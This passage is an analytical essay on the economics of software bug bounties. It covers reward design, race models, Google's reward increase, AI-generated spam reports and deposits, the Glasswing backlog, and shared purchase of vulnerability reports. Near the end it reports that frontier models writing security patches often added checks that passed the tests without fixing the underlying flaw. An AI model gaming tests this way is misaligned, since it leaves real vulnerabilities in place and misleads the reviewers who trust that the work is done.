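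We can infer less from the unclaimed reward than this suggests. A tester who has already found a flaw only has to decide when to report it. Waiting another day adds $24 to the reward but risks losing all of it to someone else who has found the same flaw. If that risk is 2% a day, the tester gains by waiting until the reward reaches $24 ÷ 0.02 = $1,200, or a little less, because a report of any other flaw would reset the reward. A reward of $1,018 may therefore mean that nobody has found a flaw, or that somebody has found one and is waiting to report it. If two testers almost never find the same flaw, they have hardly any reason to report early, and Ozment accepts that the rising reward may then be useless.

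Testers can also agree among themselves to hold out for a higher reward, so Ozment would keep the number of testers secret. An employee can plant a flaw and split the reward with an outside tester. A tester can report a flaw and then sell it to attackers before the patch comes out. Ozment would withhold part of the reward if anyone exploits the flaw before the patch, but this deters only sales worth less than the part withheld.

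The vendor can cheat too, by having an accomplice "discover" a planted flaw whenever the reward grows larger than the vendor wants to pay. A trusted third party could check reports and hold the prize money in escrow, but it might not spot the accomplice. Even an honest vendor may find the scheme expensive. If it advertises a $20,000 guarantee, it has to pay at least $20,000 for every new flaw, including ones that researchers used to report for free.

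### A race between researchers and attackers

Many programmes instead announce a price or a range for each kind of flaw, so the vendor has to work out the right level. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model this as a two-stage game. The vendor first chooses and announces a release date and its bounties. Researchers and attackers then simultaneously decide how hard to search.

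Suppose $n$ expert researchers and $m$ attackers are looking for a severe flaw, which is still in the software at release with probability $K$. The first researcher to report it earns the bounty $p$ plus a gain in reputation worth $r$. An attacker who finds it first earns $W$ and costs the vendor $T$. (Less skilled researchers look only for minor flaws, which attackers ignore.) Each searcher's chance of being first is

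$$P_i = \frac{1}{n+m}\left(1 + e_i - \bar e_{-i}\right)$$

where $e_i$ is that person's effort and $\bar e_{-i}$ is the average effort of everyone else. Effort costs $c\,e^2/2$, with $c = c_w$ for researchers and $c = c_b$ for attackers. A little more effort raises the chance of winning by $1/(n+m)$ per unit, and the prize exists with probability $K$. Setting this gain equal to the extra cost gives

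$$e_{\text{researcher}} = \frac{K(r+p)}{(n+m)\,c_w}, \qquad e_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{K\,W}{(n+m)\,c_b}$$

The bounty doesn't appear in the attacker's formula, so attackers search as hard as before but lose more often because researchers search harder. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, 2026) prefer another version of the model, in which each side also adjusts to the other's effort.

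For example, suppose two researchers compete with two attackers, with $K = 0.5$ and both effort costs at 2. In thousands of dollars, reputation is worth 2 to a researcher, a successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and a breach costs the vendor 30. With no bounty, researchers put in an effort of 0.125 and attackers 0.625, and an attacker finds the bug first 67% of the time. A bounty of 7 raises the researchers' effort to 0.5625 and cuts the attackers' chance to 52%.

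The vendor's profit is the value of releasing the software minus expected breach losses and bounties. If $Q$ is the chance that an attacker is first, severe flaws cost the vendor $K[QT + (1-Q)p]$. In the example this comes to 10 with no bounty and 9.49 with a bounty of 7. At 14 the cost is back to 10. The best bounty, in general, is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(T + \frac{c_w}{c_b}W - r\right) - \frac{(n+m)(n+m-1)\,c_w}{2mK}$$

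which here is 19 − 12 = 7. The gain is small because the vendor also pays for reports it would have received anyway. The bounty reduces expected breach losses by 2.19 but costs 1.68 to pay out. Each extra dollar that a breach costs the vendor adds 50 cents to the best bounty, and each extra dollar of reputation takes 50 cents off, so a vendor can pay partly in public recognition.

The formula counts only the vendor's losses, so harm to users matters only if it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers for the vendor. Gal-Or and colleagues also find that a vendor with a bounty releases its software earlier, when more flaws remain. They warn that this may not hold in practice if the vendor is slow to check reports and install fixes.

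Their advice on private programmes, which only invited researchers can join, looks wrong. They conclude that the vendor should invite fewer experts than there are attackers, because each researcher searches less when more people are searching. With two attackers, their formula gives 0.8 of a researcher. But in the example above, the vendor's expected cost falls from about 11 with one researcher to 9.49 with two. The formula seems to leave out the model's assumption that everybody starts with an equal chance of being first, so adding a researcher lowers the attackers' chance even if nobody searches harder.

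The race model also treats researchers and attackers as fixed groups. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, hackers choose whether to attack or report, and a bounty can turn some would-be attackers into researchers. If that happens often, the race model understates the value of a bounty.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

The race model assumes that someone always finds a flaw, so every flaw a researcher reports is one that an attacker would otherwise have found. In fact, some flaws would have stayed hidden until the software was obsolete, and paying a bounty for one of those prevents no attack.

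Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, examined 25,358 security reports for Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox. Outside researchers, internal teams and attackers found significantly different types of flaw. This makes outsiders worth paying, because they find flaws the internal team misses, but it also means they are not concentrating on the flaws attackers use.

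Independent rediscovery was also uncommon. In the versions that ordinary users run, a second person reported the same flaw in 8.6% of cases for Chromium and 9.3% for Firefox. In development versions, the figures were 4.3% and 12.4%. These rates only roughly indicate how often attackers find the same flaws, because attackers don't file duplicate reports. The rates also cover a short period, since the average flaw in an ordinary release took 74 to 81 days to patch. Oyama and colleagues cite rediscovery rates from the research organisation RAND that range from under 1% within ninety days to about 40% over fourteen years.

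Bounties can be worthwhile even when overlap is low, if a breach would be costly enough. In the worked example, a bounty of 7 pays for itself only if at least 77% of the flaws it takes from attackers would have led to a breach. Below 53%, no bounty pays for itself. But if a breach cost ten times as much, a small bounty would be worthwhile at anything above about 5%, which is within the range of the browser figures. The case for high rewards is therefore much stronger for flaws that could do enormous damage than for bugs in general.

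### Google's July 2024 increase

Google applied roughly this idea when it raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which covers its websites and online services. Those rewards had hardly changed since 2013. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest-priority applications stayed about the same.

In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the eighteen months before the reward increase with the six months after it. Their data cover 957 confirmed bugs from 487 researchers, with duplicates removed. They left out bugs from special grants and events, which might have drawn researchers for other reasons.

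They measured the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs. They looked separately at three kinds of valuable bug: top-tier bugs, which affect Google's most sensitive domains or have global impact; high-severity bugs, which would allow especially harmful attacks; and "high merit" bugs, whose reports reviewers labeled exceptional.

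| Bugs | Monthly average before | Monthly average after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | 0.3 | 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The total rose by 12.94 bugs a month, or 37%, with an interval from 3.86 to 22.02. The top-tier elasticity is very high, but it is estimated from very few bugs. The reported averages and shares imply about six top-tier bugs in the eighteen months before the increase and twenty in the six months after, which is why the interval runs from 2 to 32. For high-merit bugs, the interval includes 1, so reports may have risen proportionally more or less than payments.

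The new prices affected reports of severe bugs much less than reports of top-tier ones. This makes some sense, since Google paid most for serious attacks on the most important targets, and a severe flaw in an obscure application did not qualify for the highest rewards. Medium-value work seems to have suffered, as the share of bugs in Google's third-highest tier, which covers ordinary applications, fell by 15 percentage points.

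Google's spending rose from about $53,000 a month before the increase to $202,000 after it, based on monthly bug counts multiplied by average payments. That is roughly $11,500 in extra spending for each additional bug. As in the race model, most of the extra money went to reports that Google would probably have received at the old prices. Whether the increase was worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage attackers could have done with the three additional top-tier bugs reported each month.

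### How much of the rise the rewards caused

A comparison of averages can't show that the higher rewards caused the rise, because other things may have changed too. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the counts after it, and tested for a jump between the two lines at that point. The test assumes that the counts would have continued smoothly if the rewards had not increased.

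The estimated jump for all bugs together was 10.08 a month, with an interval from −8.01 to 28.16, so it could easily be zero. For top-tier bugs it was 2.34, and chance alone would produce a jump that large about 3% of the time. This is the closest the study comes to a causal result. The evidence was weaker for high-merit and severe bugs, with probabilities of 7% and 42%. Testing four groups raises the chance of a false positive, and the top-tier result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for this. But top-tier bugs are also where one would expect the largest effect, and because a good bug can take months to find, a real effect might not appear as a sudden jump.

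Two other Google programmes, for abuse of its services and for open-source software, kept their reward tables unchanged. They received 367 bugs from 199 researchers. Their monthly total rose from 14.9 to 16.5, and no type of bug increased significantly. This counts against explanations that would have affected all of Google's programmes, such as a general surge of interest in bug hunting. But because there are only two comparison programmes and they cover different software, Wang and colleagues treat the comparison as a visual check rather than a formal test.

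The average payment in the comparison programmes rose by 76% even though their posted rewards had not changed, presumably because the mix of bugs or the reviewers' decisions had. Some of the 177% rise in the main programme may have the same explanation. If so, the true price increase was less than 177%, and the elasticity for all bugs is higher than 0.21.

Cloud products produced about 40% of the main programme's bugs. Google gave them their own programme in October 2024, and the announcement may also have attracted researchers. Without the cloud bugs, the total no longer rises, although top-tier and high-merit bugs still increase. Excluding the cloud bugs may understate the increase, however, because a large grant drew top researchers away from the remaining programme that December.

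Google changed its reward categories and amounts at the same time. The highest column in the old table was for applications that let an attacker take over a Google account, and the highest column in the new table is for top-tier domains or global impact. If reviewers labelled bugs differently after the change, that could explain some of the rise in top-tier bugs.

### Who found the additional bugs

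Researchers who had taken part before July 2024 accounted for much of the rise in top-tier and high-merit bugs. Evidently, they could already find such bugs, or could learn to, once the pay was high enough.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but they found more because a small group who joined after the increase was far more productive than earlier newcomers. No single researcher accounts for the difference, and none of the most productive newcomers had moved from the comparison programmes.

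Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of researcher. Professionals treat bug hunting as a major source of income and look for bugs where the rewards are high, while incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product and report it if the reward justifies the effort of writing it up. If so, raising the top reward would attract few new participants but bring in many more reports of difficult bugs, which fits the data.

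The study doesn't show whether Google's higher rewards made software safer overall, because it has no data on what the professionals were doing before. If they were hunting bugs for other companies, part of Google's gain was a loss for those companies and their users. If they would otherwise have sold the bugs to buyers who keep them secret, the public benefit was larger than Google's own.

### The older estimate from HackerOne

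Before the Google study, the main evidence suggested that larger bounties brought in few extra reports. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations and over 50,000 valid reports from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other companies, from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated that the elasticity of reports with respect to bounty size was 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme. By their main estimate, doubling the average bounty brought in about half a report more a month, while the median programme received four reports a month.

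They concluded that reputation, experience or altruism motivates most researchers, and that companies with little money can still run useful programmes. They also expected their estimate to be too low, because they couldn't control for the severity of bugs. Severe bugs pay more and are harder to find, so a month with a high average payment may have few reports even if researchers care about money.

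Google's elasticity for all bugs, 0.21, is almost the same as Sridhar and Ng's. The two studies disagree much less than their conclusions suggest, because Sridhar and Ng counted every valid report equally and would have missed a shift from ordinary bugs to important ones. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners were the least sensitive to price and the best hackers the most, which is roughly what happened at Google. Raising all bounties is therefore a poor use of money for a company that wants more reports of any kind. Raising only the top bounties looks more promising, at least for a company with Google's reputation and budget.

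### Rewards since AI tools spread

Wang and colleagues chose to end their main analysis in December 2024. During 2025, bug hunters began using AI tools and other companies raised their rewards. Google also added AI products to one of the comparison programmes, which spoiled the comparison. The main programme's total kept growing until at least September 2025 and more newcomers joined, but top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off late in the year. Higher rewards, better tools and a shrinking number of flaws left to find could each explain part of this.

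The 2024 elasticities come from people whose time and skill limited how much they could find. If software now does most of the searching, a higher reward might bring in many more reports, because anyone can buy more computing time. Or it might bring in almost nothing new, if everyone's tools find the same flaws and people would have reported them at the old reward. Neither study measured the effort of checking worthless reports, which AI has made much easier to produce.

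In the race model, the best bounty rises when search costs fall. If search costs in the worked example fall by 20% for both sides, the best bounty rises from 7,000 to 9,400 dollars and the attackers' chance of being first falls from 52% to 46%, because each dollar of bounty buys more searching. If costs fall by 20% for attackers alone, the best bounty is 8,250 dollars, and even with this higher bounty the attackers' chance of being first rises to 55%.

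Ozment's rising reward might work better now than it would have in 2004. If AI tools raise the risk of rediscovery from 2% to 10% a day, the tester in the earlier example should wait only while the reward is below $240. The starting reward is already higher than that, so the tester should report at once.

A vendor can't work out the right reward from its own records. Oyama and colleagues point out that reports and payments reveal something about researchers' effort, but there is no record of how hard attackers are searching, what it costs them or how much they expect to gain.

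## Filtering worthless bug reports without losing the useful ones

Turso, a database company, used to pay $1,000 for each confirmed bug that corrupted data. According to *AI Spam Submissions Killed Turso's $1,000 Bug Bounty Program*, it ended the programme because someone with an AI tool could write a bogus report in about a minute, while Turso's staff needed hours to check one.

When a report costs almost nothing to write, paying for valid reports also encourages guessing. Suppose the reward is $1,000, a guess has a 5% chance of being valid, and an AI tool writes it up for $1. Each guess earns the sender an average of 0.05 × 1,000 − 1 = $49, so the sender gains by submitting as many as possible. If checking a report costs the vendor $100, each valid bug found by guessing costs it an average of $3,000, made up of $2,000 to check twenty guesses and $1,000 for the reward. A valid bug from a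 researcher who is right 60% of the time costs the vendor about $1,170.

The 5% is realistic. By early July 2025, about that share of the year's reports to curl had turned out to be genuine, as its founder Daniel Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). (curl is a free data-transfer tool built into phones, cars and televisions.)

Cutting the reward does little to discourage guessing. At these odds, guessing is profitable whenever the reward exceeds $20, and researchers who spend days on a bug would give up long before the reward fell that low.

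### Deposits and refunds

A vendor can instead ask for a deposit and keep it if the report is invalid. With reward $R$, deposit $D$, a chance $q$ of being valid and a cost $c$ of producing the report, sending it is worth

$$qR - (1-q)D - c$$

The guesser's expected profit per report is 50 − 0.95$D$ − 1, so guessing loses money once the deposit exceeds about $51.58. At that deposit, a researcher who is right 60% of the time expects 600 − 0.4 × 51.58, or about $579 a report, before counting the time spent on it.

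The deposit has to grow with the reward. A $100 deposit makes a guess with a 5% chance of being right unprofitable only for rewards up to $1,920. The deposit also has to grow as guesses improve. If AI tools raise the chance of being right to 20%, a $1,000 reward needs a deposit of about $249.

Deposits are hardest on honest beginners. A newcomer who is right 20% of the time can expect to earn $200 per report without the deposit and $159 with it, which may still be worth the effort. But a newcomer with only $100 to spare has an 80% chance of losing the first deposit, and then can't afford a second. Even a researcher who never loses a deposit has money tied up until someone checks the report, which could take a long time if many reports are waiting.

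Refunding deposits for honest mistakes helps with part of this problem. The bounty platform Cantina lets programmes require deposits. Under its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, researchers get their deposit back if the report is valid, or if it is invalid but made in good faith. They lose it for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, and for exaggerating a flaw's severity.

If reviewers recognise an invalid guess as spam only half the time, the deposit has to be about $103 to deter guessing. If they also mistake 5% of honest failures for spam, the newcomer expects to lose about $4 a report, compared with $41 under the strict rule. Refunds therefore make honest mistakes much cheaper, but the newcomer needs twice as much cash to take part.

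Refunds also require someone to judge whether a bad report was sincere, which takes more time than judging whether it was right. According to Oyama and colleagues, the platform keeps forfeited deposits, so it gains when its reviewers call a report spam. Paying the deposits to a third party would remove that incentive.

Cantina originally took deposits only in a cryptocurrency. On a later version of its page, researchers pay through Stripe, a payment processor, and the example of a required deposit is $10 in one place and $100 in another. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, a $10 deposit is enough to deter guessing only for rewards up to $210.

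### Demonstrations, reputation and caps

Another approach is to require a *proof of concept*, a working demonstration of the flaw. Oyama and colleagues report that GitHub introduced stricter rules of this kind in May 2026. In the example, a requirement that adds $50 of work to each guess deters guessing about as well as the deposit does. Honest researchers also have to do this work, and they can't get it back as they would a deposit, but someone who has found a real flaw has often already built most of the demonstration.

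Unlike a deposit, a demonstration of the flaw makes a report faster to check, but some flaws are hard to demonstrate legally. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers closed the reports without paying because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. AI tools can also write demonstrations, so requiring one will probably become less effective at deterring worthless reports over time.

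Reputation thresholds limit reporting to people with a good record. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than its security team could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced a minimum score of 1.0 on Signal, the platform HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. At first, newcomers without a score could send a few reports. On 19 February the project ended this exception and told newcomers to contact its security staff on Slack.

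That second step was probably hard to avoid. A bad score does little to deter spammers if they can open new accounts and newcomers are exempt from the threshold. But if all programmes adopted this rule, new researchers, including good ones, could never earn a first score. Sherlock, a platform for auditing blockchain code, uses a milder version in which researchers can submit reports but aren't paid until enough of their reports have proved valid.

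Submission caps limit how many reports each person can send. Immunefi allows newly registered researchers one report a day until their first paid report, and Code4rena sets limits according to past accuracy. A cap shortens the queue but doesn't make guessing unprofitable. A daily guess is still worth $49, and someone with ten accounts can send ten. Caps therefore work best alongside identity checks or bans. Bugcrowd, whose queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, announced permanent bans in March 2026 for people who send reports in bulk in the hope that some will pay.

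### Getting researchers to check their own reports

Researchers who aren't guessing may still send reports they haven't checked properly. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modelled this problem in *Banishing misaligned incentives for validating reports in bug-bounty platforms* (2016), accounting for both the validation of reports and what organisations spend on processing them.

Researchers can have too little incentive to check a finding before reporting it. Suppose a researcher finds a possible flaw that has a 50% chance of being real, and could find out whether it is with $40 worth of work. Half the time, this work would save the vendor the $100 it spends on checking an invalid report, so it is worth $50 on average and the researcher should do it. But with no deposit, the researcher gains nothing from checking. Even the $51.58 deposit is too low, because checking would save the researcher only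 about $26 on average, which is less than the $40 of work.

A deposit of $100, equal to the vendor's cost, gives the researcher the right incentive. It also lets a researcher whose own check of the flaw would cost $60 leave the checking to the vendor, which is cheaper overall. A minimum accuracy score might push both of them to check.

Full refunds for honest mistakes remove the deposit's incentive to avoid them, since a sincere but careless researcher gets the money back. A partial refund would make mistakes less costly while leaving some reason to avoid them.

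Oyama and colleagues point out that the 2016 model has no race between researchers and attackers. It therefore can't show how much a vendor loses when its screening drives researchers away.

### When screening drives researchers away

Oyama and colleagues add that loss to a version of Gal-Or and colleagues' race model. They represent deposits, demonstrations and other hurdles by a single participation cost $f$, which researchers pay and attackers don't. Researchers join until the expected payoff from searching only just covers that cost:

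$$K P\,(r+p) - \tfrac{1}{2}c_w e^2 = f$$

In the race model's notation, the left side is a researcher's expected reward minus the cost of effort. If $n$ researchers join, the vendor also pays $\beta n e$ for triage, where $\beta$ is the cost of handling the reports that one unit of searching produces.

In their main example there are ten attackers, a breach costs the vendor 30 and the bounty stays at 20.46. The participation cost rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750. All of these are units of the model, not dollars. The results below follow from the figures they report:

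| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers taking part | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per researcher | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Expected breach losses | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounty payments | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Vendor's cost before triage | 13.10 | 14.28 |

The remaining researchers search harder because they have fewer rivals, but total effort falls by 60%. The vendor saves 2.4 on bounties and loses 3.6 more to breaches, so it is about 1.18 worse off before counting triage. But it also has 5.57 fewer units of searching to process, so the stricter rule helps the vendor only if the triage burden per unit of searching is above 1.18 ÷ 5.57, or about 0.211.

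A platform could easily overlook the harm because its statistics on individual researchers improve. Each researcher's chance of being first to find a flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, even though attackers find flaws first more often.

With the same base numbers, however, a vendor that resets its bounty whenever the rules change never gains from the stricter rule. If it wants fewer reports, it can lower its bounty and save money, whereas the stricter rule makes researchers more expensive to attract. At a triage burden of 0.2, the vendor responds to the stricter rule by raising its bounty from 17.3 to 19.7 to win back some researchers, and its total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

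Some vendors reset their bounties. GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half from 27 July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw now earns a fixed $10,000 in the public programme, while invited researchers can earn $30,000 or more. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Google also lowered rewards for Chrome bugs, some to a tenth of the old amount.

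The model's main limitation is that it contains no spam. Every report comes from a skilled researcher looking for severe flaws, so stricter rules reduce triage only by driving those researchers away. The model therefore includes a cost of screening but not its main benefit. If the stricter rule also stopped bogus reports that had been costing the vendor more than 1.18 to check (about 9% of its other costs), it would lower the vendor's total costs even at a triage burden of zero. The argument about resetting the bounty is also weaker, because cheap AI tools caused the flood of bogus reports, and a lower bounty may not stop it.

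Oyama and colleagues offer vendors a practical test of stricter rules. The extra breach losses can't exceed the drop in valid severe reports multiplied by the cost of a breach. If stricter rules led to two fewer such reports a year and a breach would cost $100,000, savings of more than $200,000 would show that the rules had helped. Smaller savings wouldn't show whether the rules had helped, since attackers might never have found those two flaws.

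They conclude that a filter that targets worthless reports is better than a barrier for everyone, provided the filter rarely rejects genuine reports. This seems right, but most programmes lack such a filter.

### Three programmes stop paying

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (January 2026), Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for bug reports at the end of that month. Since April 2019 the programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But the share of reports that were valid had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, and Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to make things up.

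He rejected an entrance fee for reporters because he thought international payments and disputed charges would make more work for the project, and that some people with real findings wouldn't pay. A refundable deposit would have much the same problems.

Reports dropped substantially after the rewards ended, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). The project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which may have contributed to the drop. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Money can't fully explain the original flood, because HackerOne's figures showed that report numbers were flat or falling slightly at comparable open-source programmes that also paid.

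That spring HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that was backed by software companies and had paid for curl's rewards and many others. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the fund had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and that HackerOne thought this was no longer the right split because of AI. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* noted that HackerOne's statement did not make clear whether the problem was bad reports or too many good ones. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project also stopped paying because it had no bounty budget of its own.

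In March, Google began requiring better proof from people reporting flaws in its open-source software, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). This evidently wasn't enough. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the programme from 1 October, and said that the vast majority of a growing number of automated reports were invalid. The programme remains open for supply-chain flaws, which affect how software is built and distributed, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

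As of early December 2026, none of the three appears to have resumed the payments it stopped. The Internet Bug Bounty was still paused in late May, when HackerOne told reporters it was considering changes, according to Blizine (2026). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

### When the reports are valid

Reports to curl became more frequent and better around March 2026. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that the project was getting more than one a day, about twice as many as in 2025, and that their quality was higher than ever. Halfway through one release cycle, the project had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record. It offered no bounty, so finding flaws now took so little effort that people did it without pay.

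Deposits don't help when valid reports arrive faster than a project can fix the flaws, because people who send valid reports get their money back. If a project can fix five flaws a week and receives seven valid reports a week, its backlog grows by about a hundred a year, even with no bad reports. A deposit large enough to discourage valid reports would shorten the queue, but the flaws would remain for attackers to find.

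Ranking flaws by severity helps more. The flaws researchers have found in curl in recent years were all of low or medium severity. An overloaded project could reasonably postpone minor flaws or refuse to pay for them, as long as someone has time to work out which ones are minor.

Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gives security researchers access to its models, is the largest public example of the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November the project had produced 37,966 findings, of which the ledger listed 7,349. After removing duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 remained. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to maintainers who had not yet fixed them, and had not yet reported another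 193. Only 217 were marked as fixed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that findings had risen by 11,813 since early September and fixes by only 15. But the ledger probably makes the project look worse than it is. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patches among 5,087 flaws it had disclosed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software.

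Even Anthropic's count shows maintainers falling behind. In May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November, the share of disclosed flaws with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of those flaws had been reported recently, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic.

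Checking is a bottleneck too. Poireault reports that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and triage the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Stenberg received 45 reports through the project. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

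A deposit would have little effect here, because Anthropic isn't sending reports to collect bounties, and $100 for each of Stenberg's 45 reports would total only $4,500. A fee that the project keeps would be more useful, because it could pay for the time spent checking reports even if it didn't change what Anthropic sends.

AI could also write the patches, but it has not done this reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to attack without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only part of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. We can't tell from six hard cases how the models would do on ordinary bugs, and newer models may well be better. But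 if skilled engineers have to review every patch, their time remains scarce.

Bounty money could go towards repairs. Google still pays for security improvements to its open-source projects through a separate programme, and HackerOne's complaint about the Internet Bug Bounty's balance also supports this idea. Stenberg wants companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project can hire more developers. But companies get the repaired software whether or not they pay, and he doesn't expect much to change.

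## Getting defenders to share the cost of security

A mechanism can give companies that use software like curl a reason to pay for security if it can withhold the benefit, even briefly, from those that don't contribute. Otherwise, getting them to pay is much harder.

### Buying a vulnerability report together

Suppose a researcher wants $100,000 for a report on a new flaw. Having the report for its whole useful life is worth $90,000 to one firm, $80,000 to another and $20,000 to each of two others, so none of them would buy it alone. Each firm's valuation is known only to that firm. Brokers usually charge a flat yearly subscription, but Guo, Yang and Babar (2020) point out in *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* that this makes customers without Windows pay for warnings about Windows.

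A simple alternative is to take bids and find the largest $k$ such that $k$ firms each bid at least $1/k$ of the cost. Those firms split the cost equally and the others get nothing. Here the two large firms pay $50,000 each. The rule is strategy-proof, since bidding less can only shrink the group and never lowers a firm's share. It is budget-balanced, and individually rational if staying out is worth zero. But the two small firms don't get the report, even though giving it to them would cost nothing.

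Guo and colleagues replace this permanent exclusion with a delay. The flaw's useful life runs from 0 to 1, and a firm that gets the report at time $t$ values it at $v_i(1-t)$. Firms that pay get the report at once, and everyone else gets it free at a deadline $d$. Paying therefore buys only a head start, worth $d\,v_i$. With a deadline of 0.625, the second firm values the head start at 0.625 × 80,000 = $50,000, just enough to cover its share. The small firms have the report free for the last 37.5% of the flaw's useful life, which is worth $7,500 to each of them.

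The payment follows Myerson's formula, where the amount a firm wins is the share of the life it enjoys. A firm gets the last $1-d$ of the life whatever it bids, and the whole life if it bids at least the cost divided by $kd$. In that case it pays this threshold times the extra $d$, which equals the cost divided by $k$, an equal share.

The deadline $d$ is hard to choose. If it is too short, nobody pays for the head start, but the rule still requires that everyone get the report at $d$, so someone else has to pay $100,000.

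### Letting the bids set the deadline

The organiser could instead use the bids to find the shortest deadline at which some group will pay. The organiser then never promises a report that nobody has paid for, but firms can gain by lying. In the paper's example, scaled to the same price, the small firms value the report at $26,000 each. If everyone is honest, the deadline is again 0.625 and the large firms pay $50,000 each. If the second large firm instead bids $26,000, the shortest workable deadline rises to about 0.96 and all four firms pay $25,000 each. The second large firm gets the report at once either way, so lying saves it $25,000.

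The simple rule would have worked better here, because all four firms would have paid $25,000 and nobody would have waited. The shortest deadline that raises the money doesn't always give the shortest wait, because more firms may pay if the deadline is longer.

To restore strategy-proofness, Guo and colleagues assign each firm to one of two groups by flipping a coin. They calculate each group's shortest workable deadline and apply it to the other group, so no firm can influence the deadline it faces. The group with the shorter workable deadline gets the longer one, so it can certainly raise the money, and it pays for the report. The other group can't raise the money under the shorter deadline, so it gets the report free at its own deadline.

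This mechanism has a *competitive ratio* of 4 for the maximum delay, meaning that the longest wait, averaged over the coin flips, is at most four times as long as under the rule that sets the deadline from everyone's bids. That benchmark rule isn't strategy-proof, but no strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism does at least as well for every set of valuations and better for some. The guarantee assumes that no firm values the report at more than its full cost, and that at least one firm doesn't pay under the benchmark rule.

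A ratio of 4 is a weak guarantee for a small group. The wait can't exceed 1, so the guarantee adds nothing unless the benchmark deadline is below 0.25. For the deadline to be that low, the paying firms must together value the report at more than four times its price. In the first example, the coin flips put the two large firms in different groups half the time. Neither group can then raise $100,000, so nobody gets the report.

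The simple rule also does better in the paper's simulations. With ten firms whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and the full cost, the longest wait averages 0.68 under the two-group mechanism and 0.65 under the simple rule. When most valuations are close to half the cost, the averages are 0.54 and 0.15.

*Cost Sharing Public Project with Minimum Release Delay* (Guo, Goel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism that does much better with large groups. It fixes the deadline in advance and gives a firm the free period only if the others would have raised the money without that firm. Without this condition, a firm might bid too much to rescue a failing purchase and collect the free period. In small groups, the condition can delay the report even for firms that pay. With a deadline of 0.625, the purchase in the first example needs both large firms, so neither gets the free period,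 and each pays $50,000 but still waits until 0.375 for the report.

In a large group, few firms' contributions are essential. Suppose 500 firms have valuations spread evenly from zero to $100,000, and the deadline is 1% of the report's life. About 360 of them would pay roughly $280 each, and the rest would wait until the deadline. The expected longest wait is about 1% of the report's life, compared with 63% under the simple rule. But the report is worth about $25 million to these firms in total, so raising $100,000 shouldn't be hard. If the report's useful life is a year, the contributing firms must also care enough about a head start of less than four days to pay for it.

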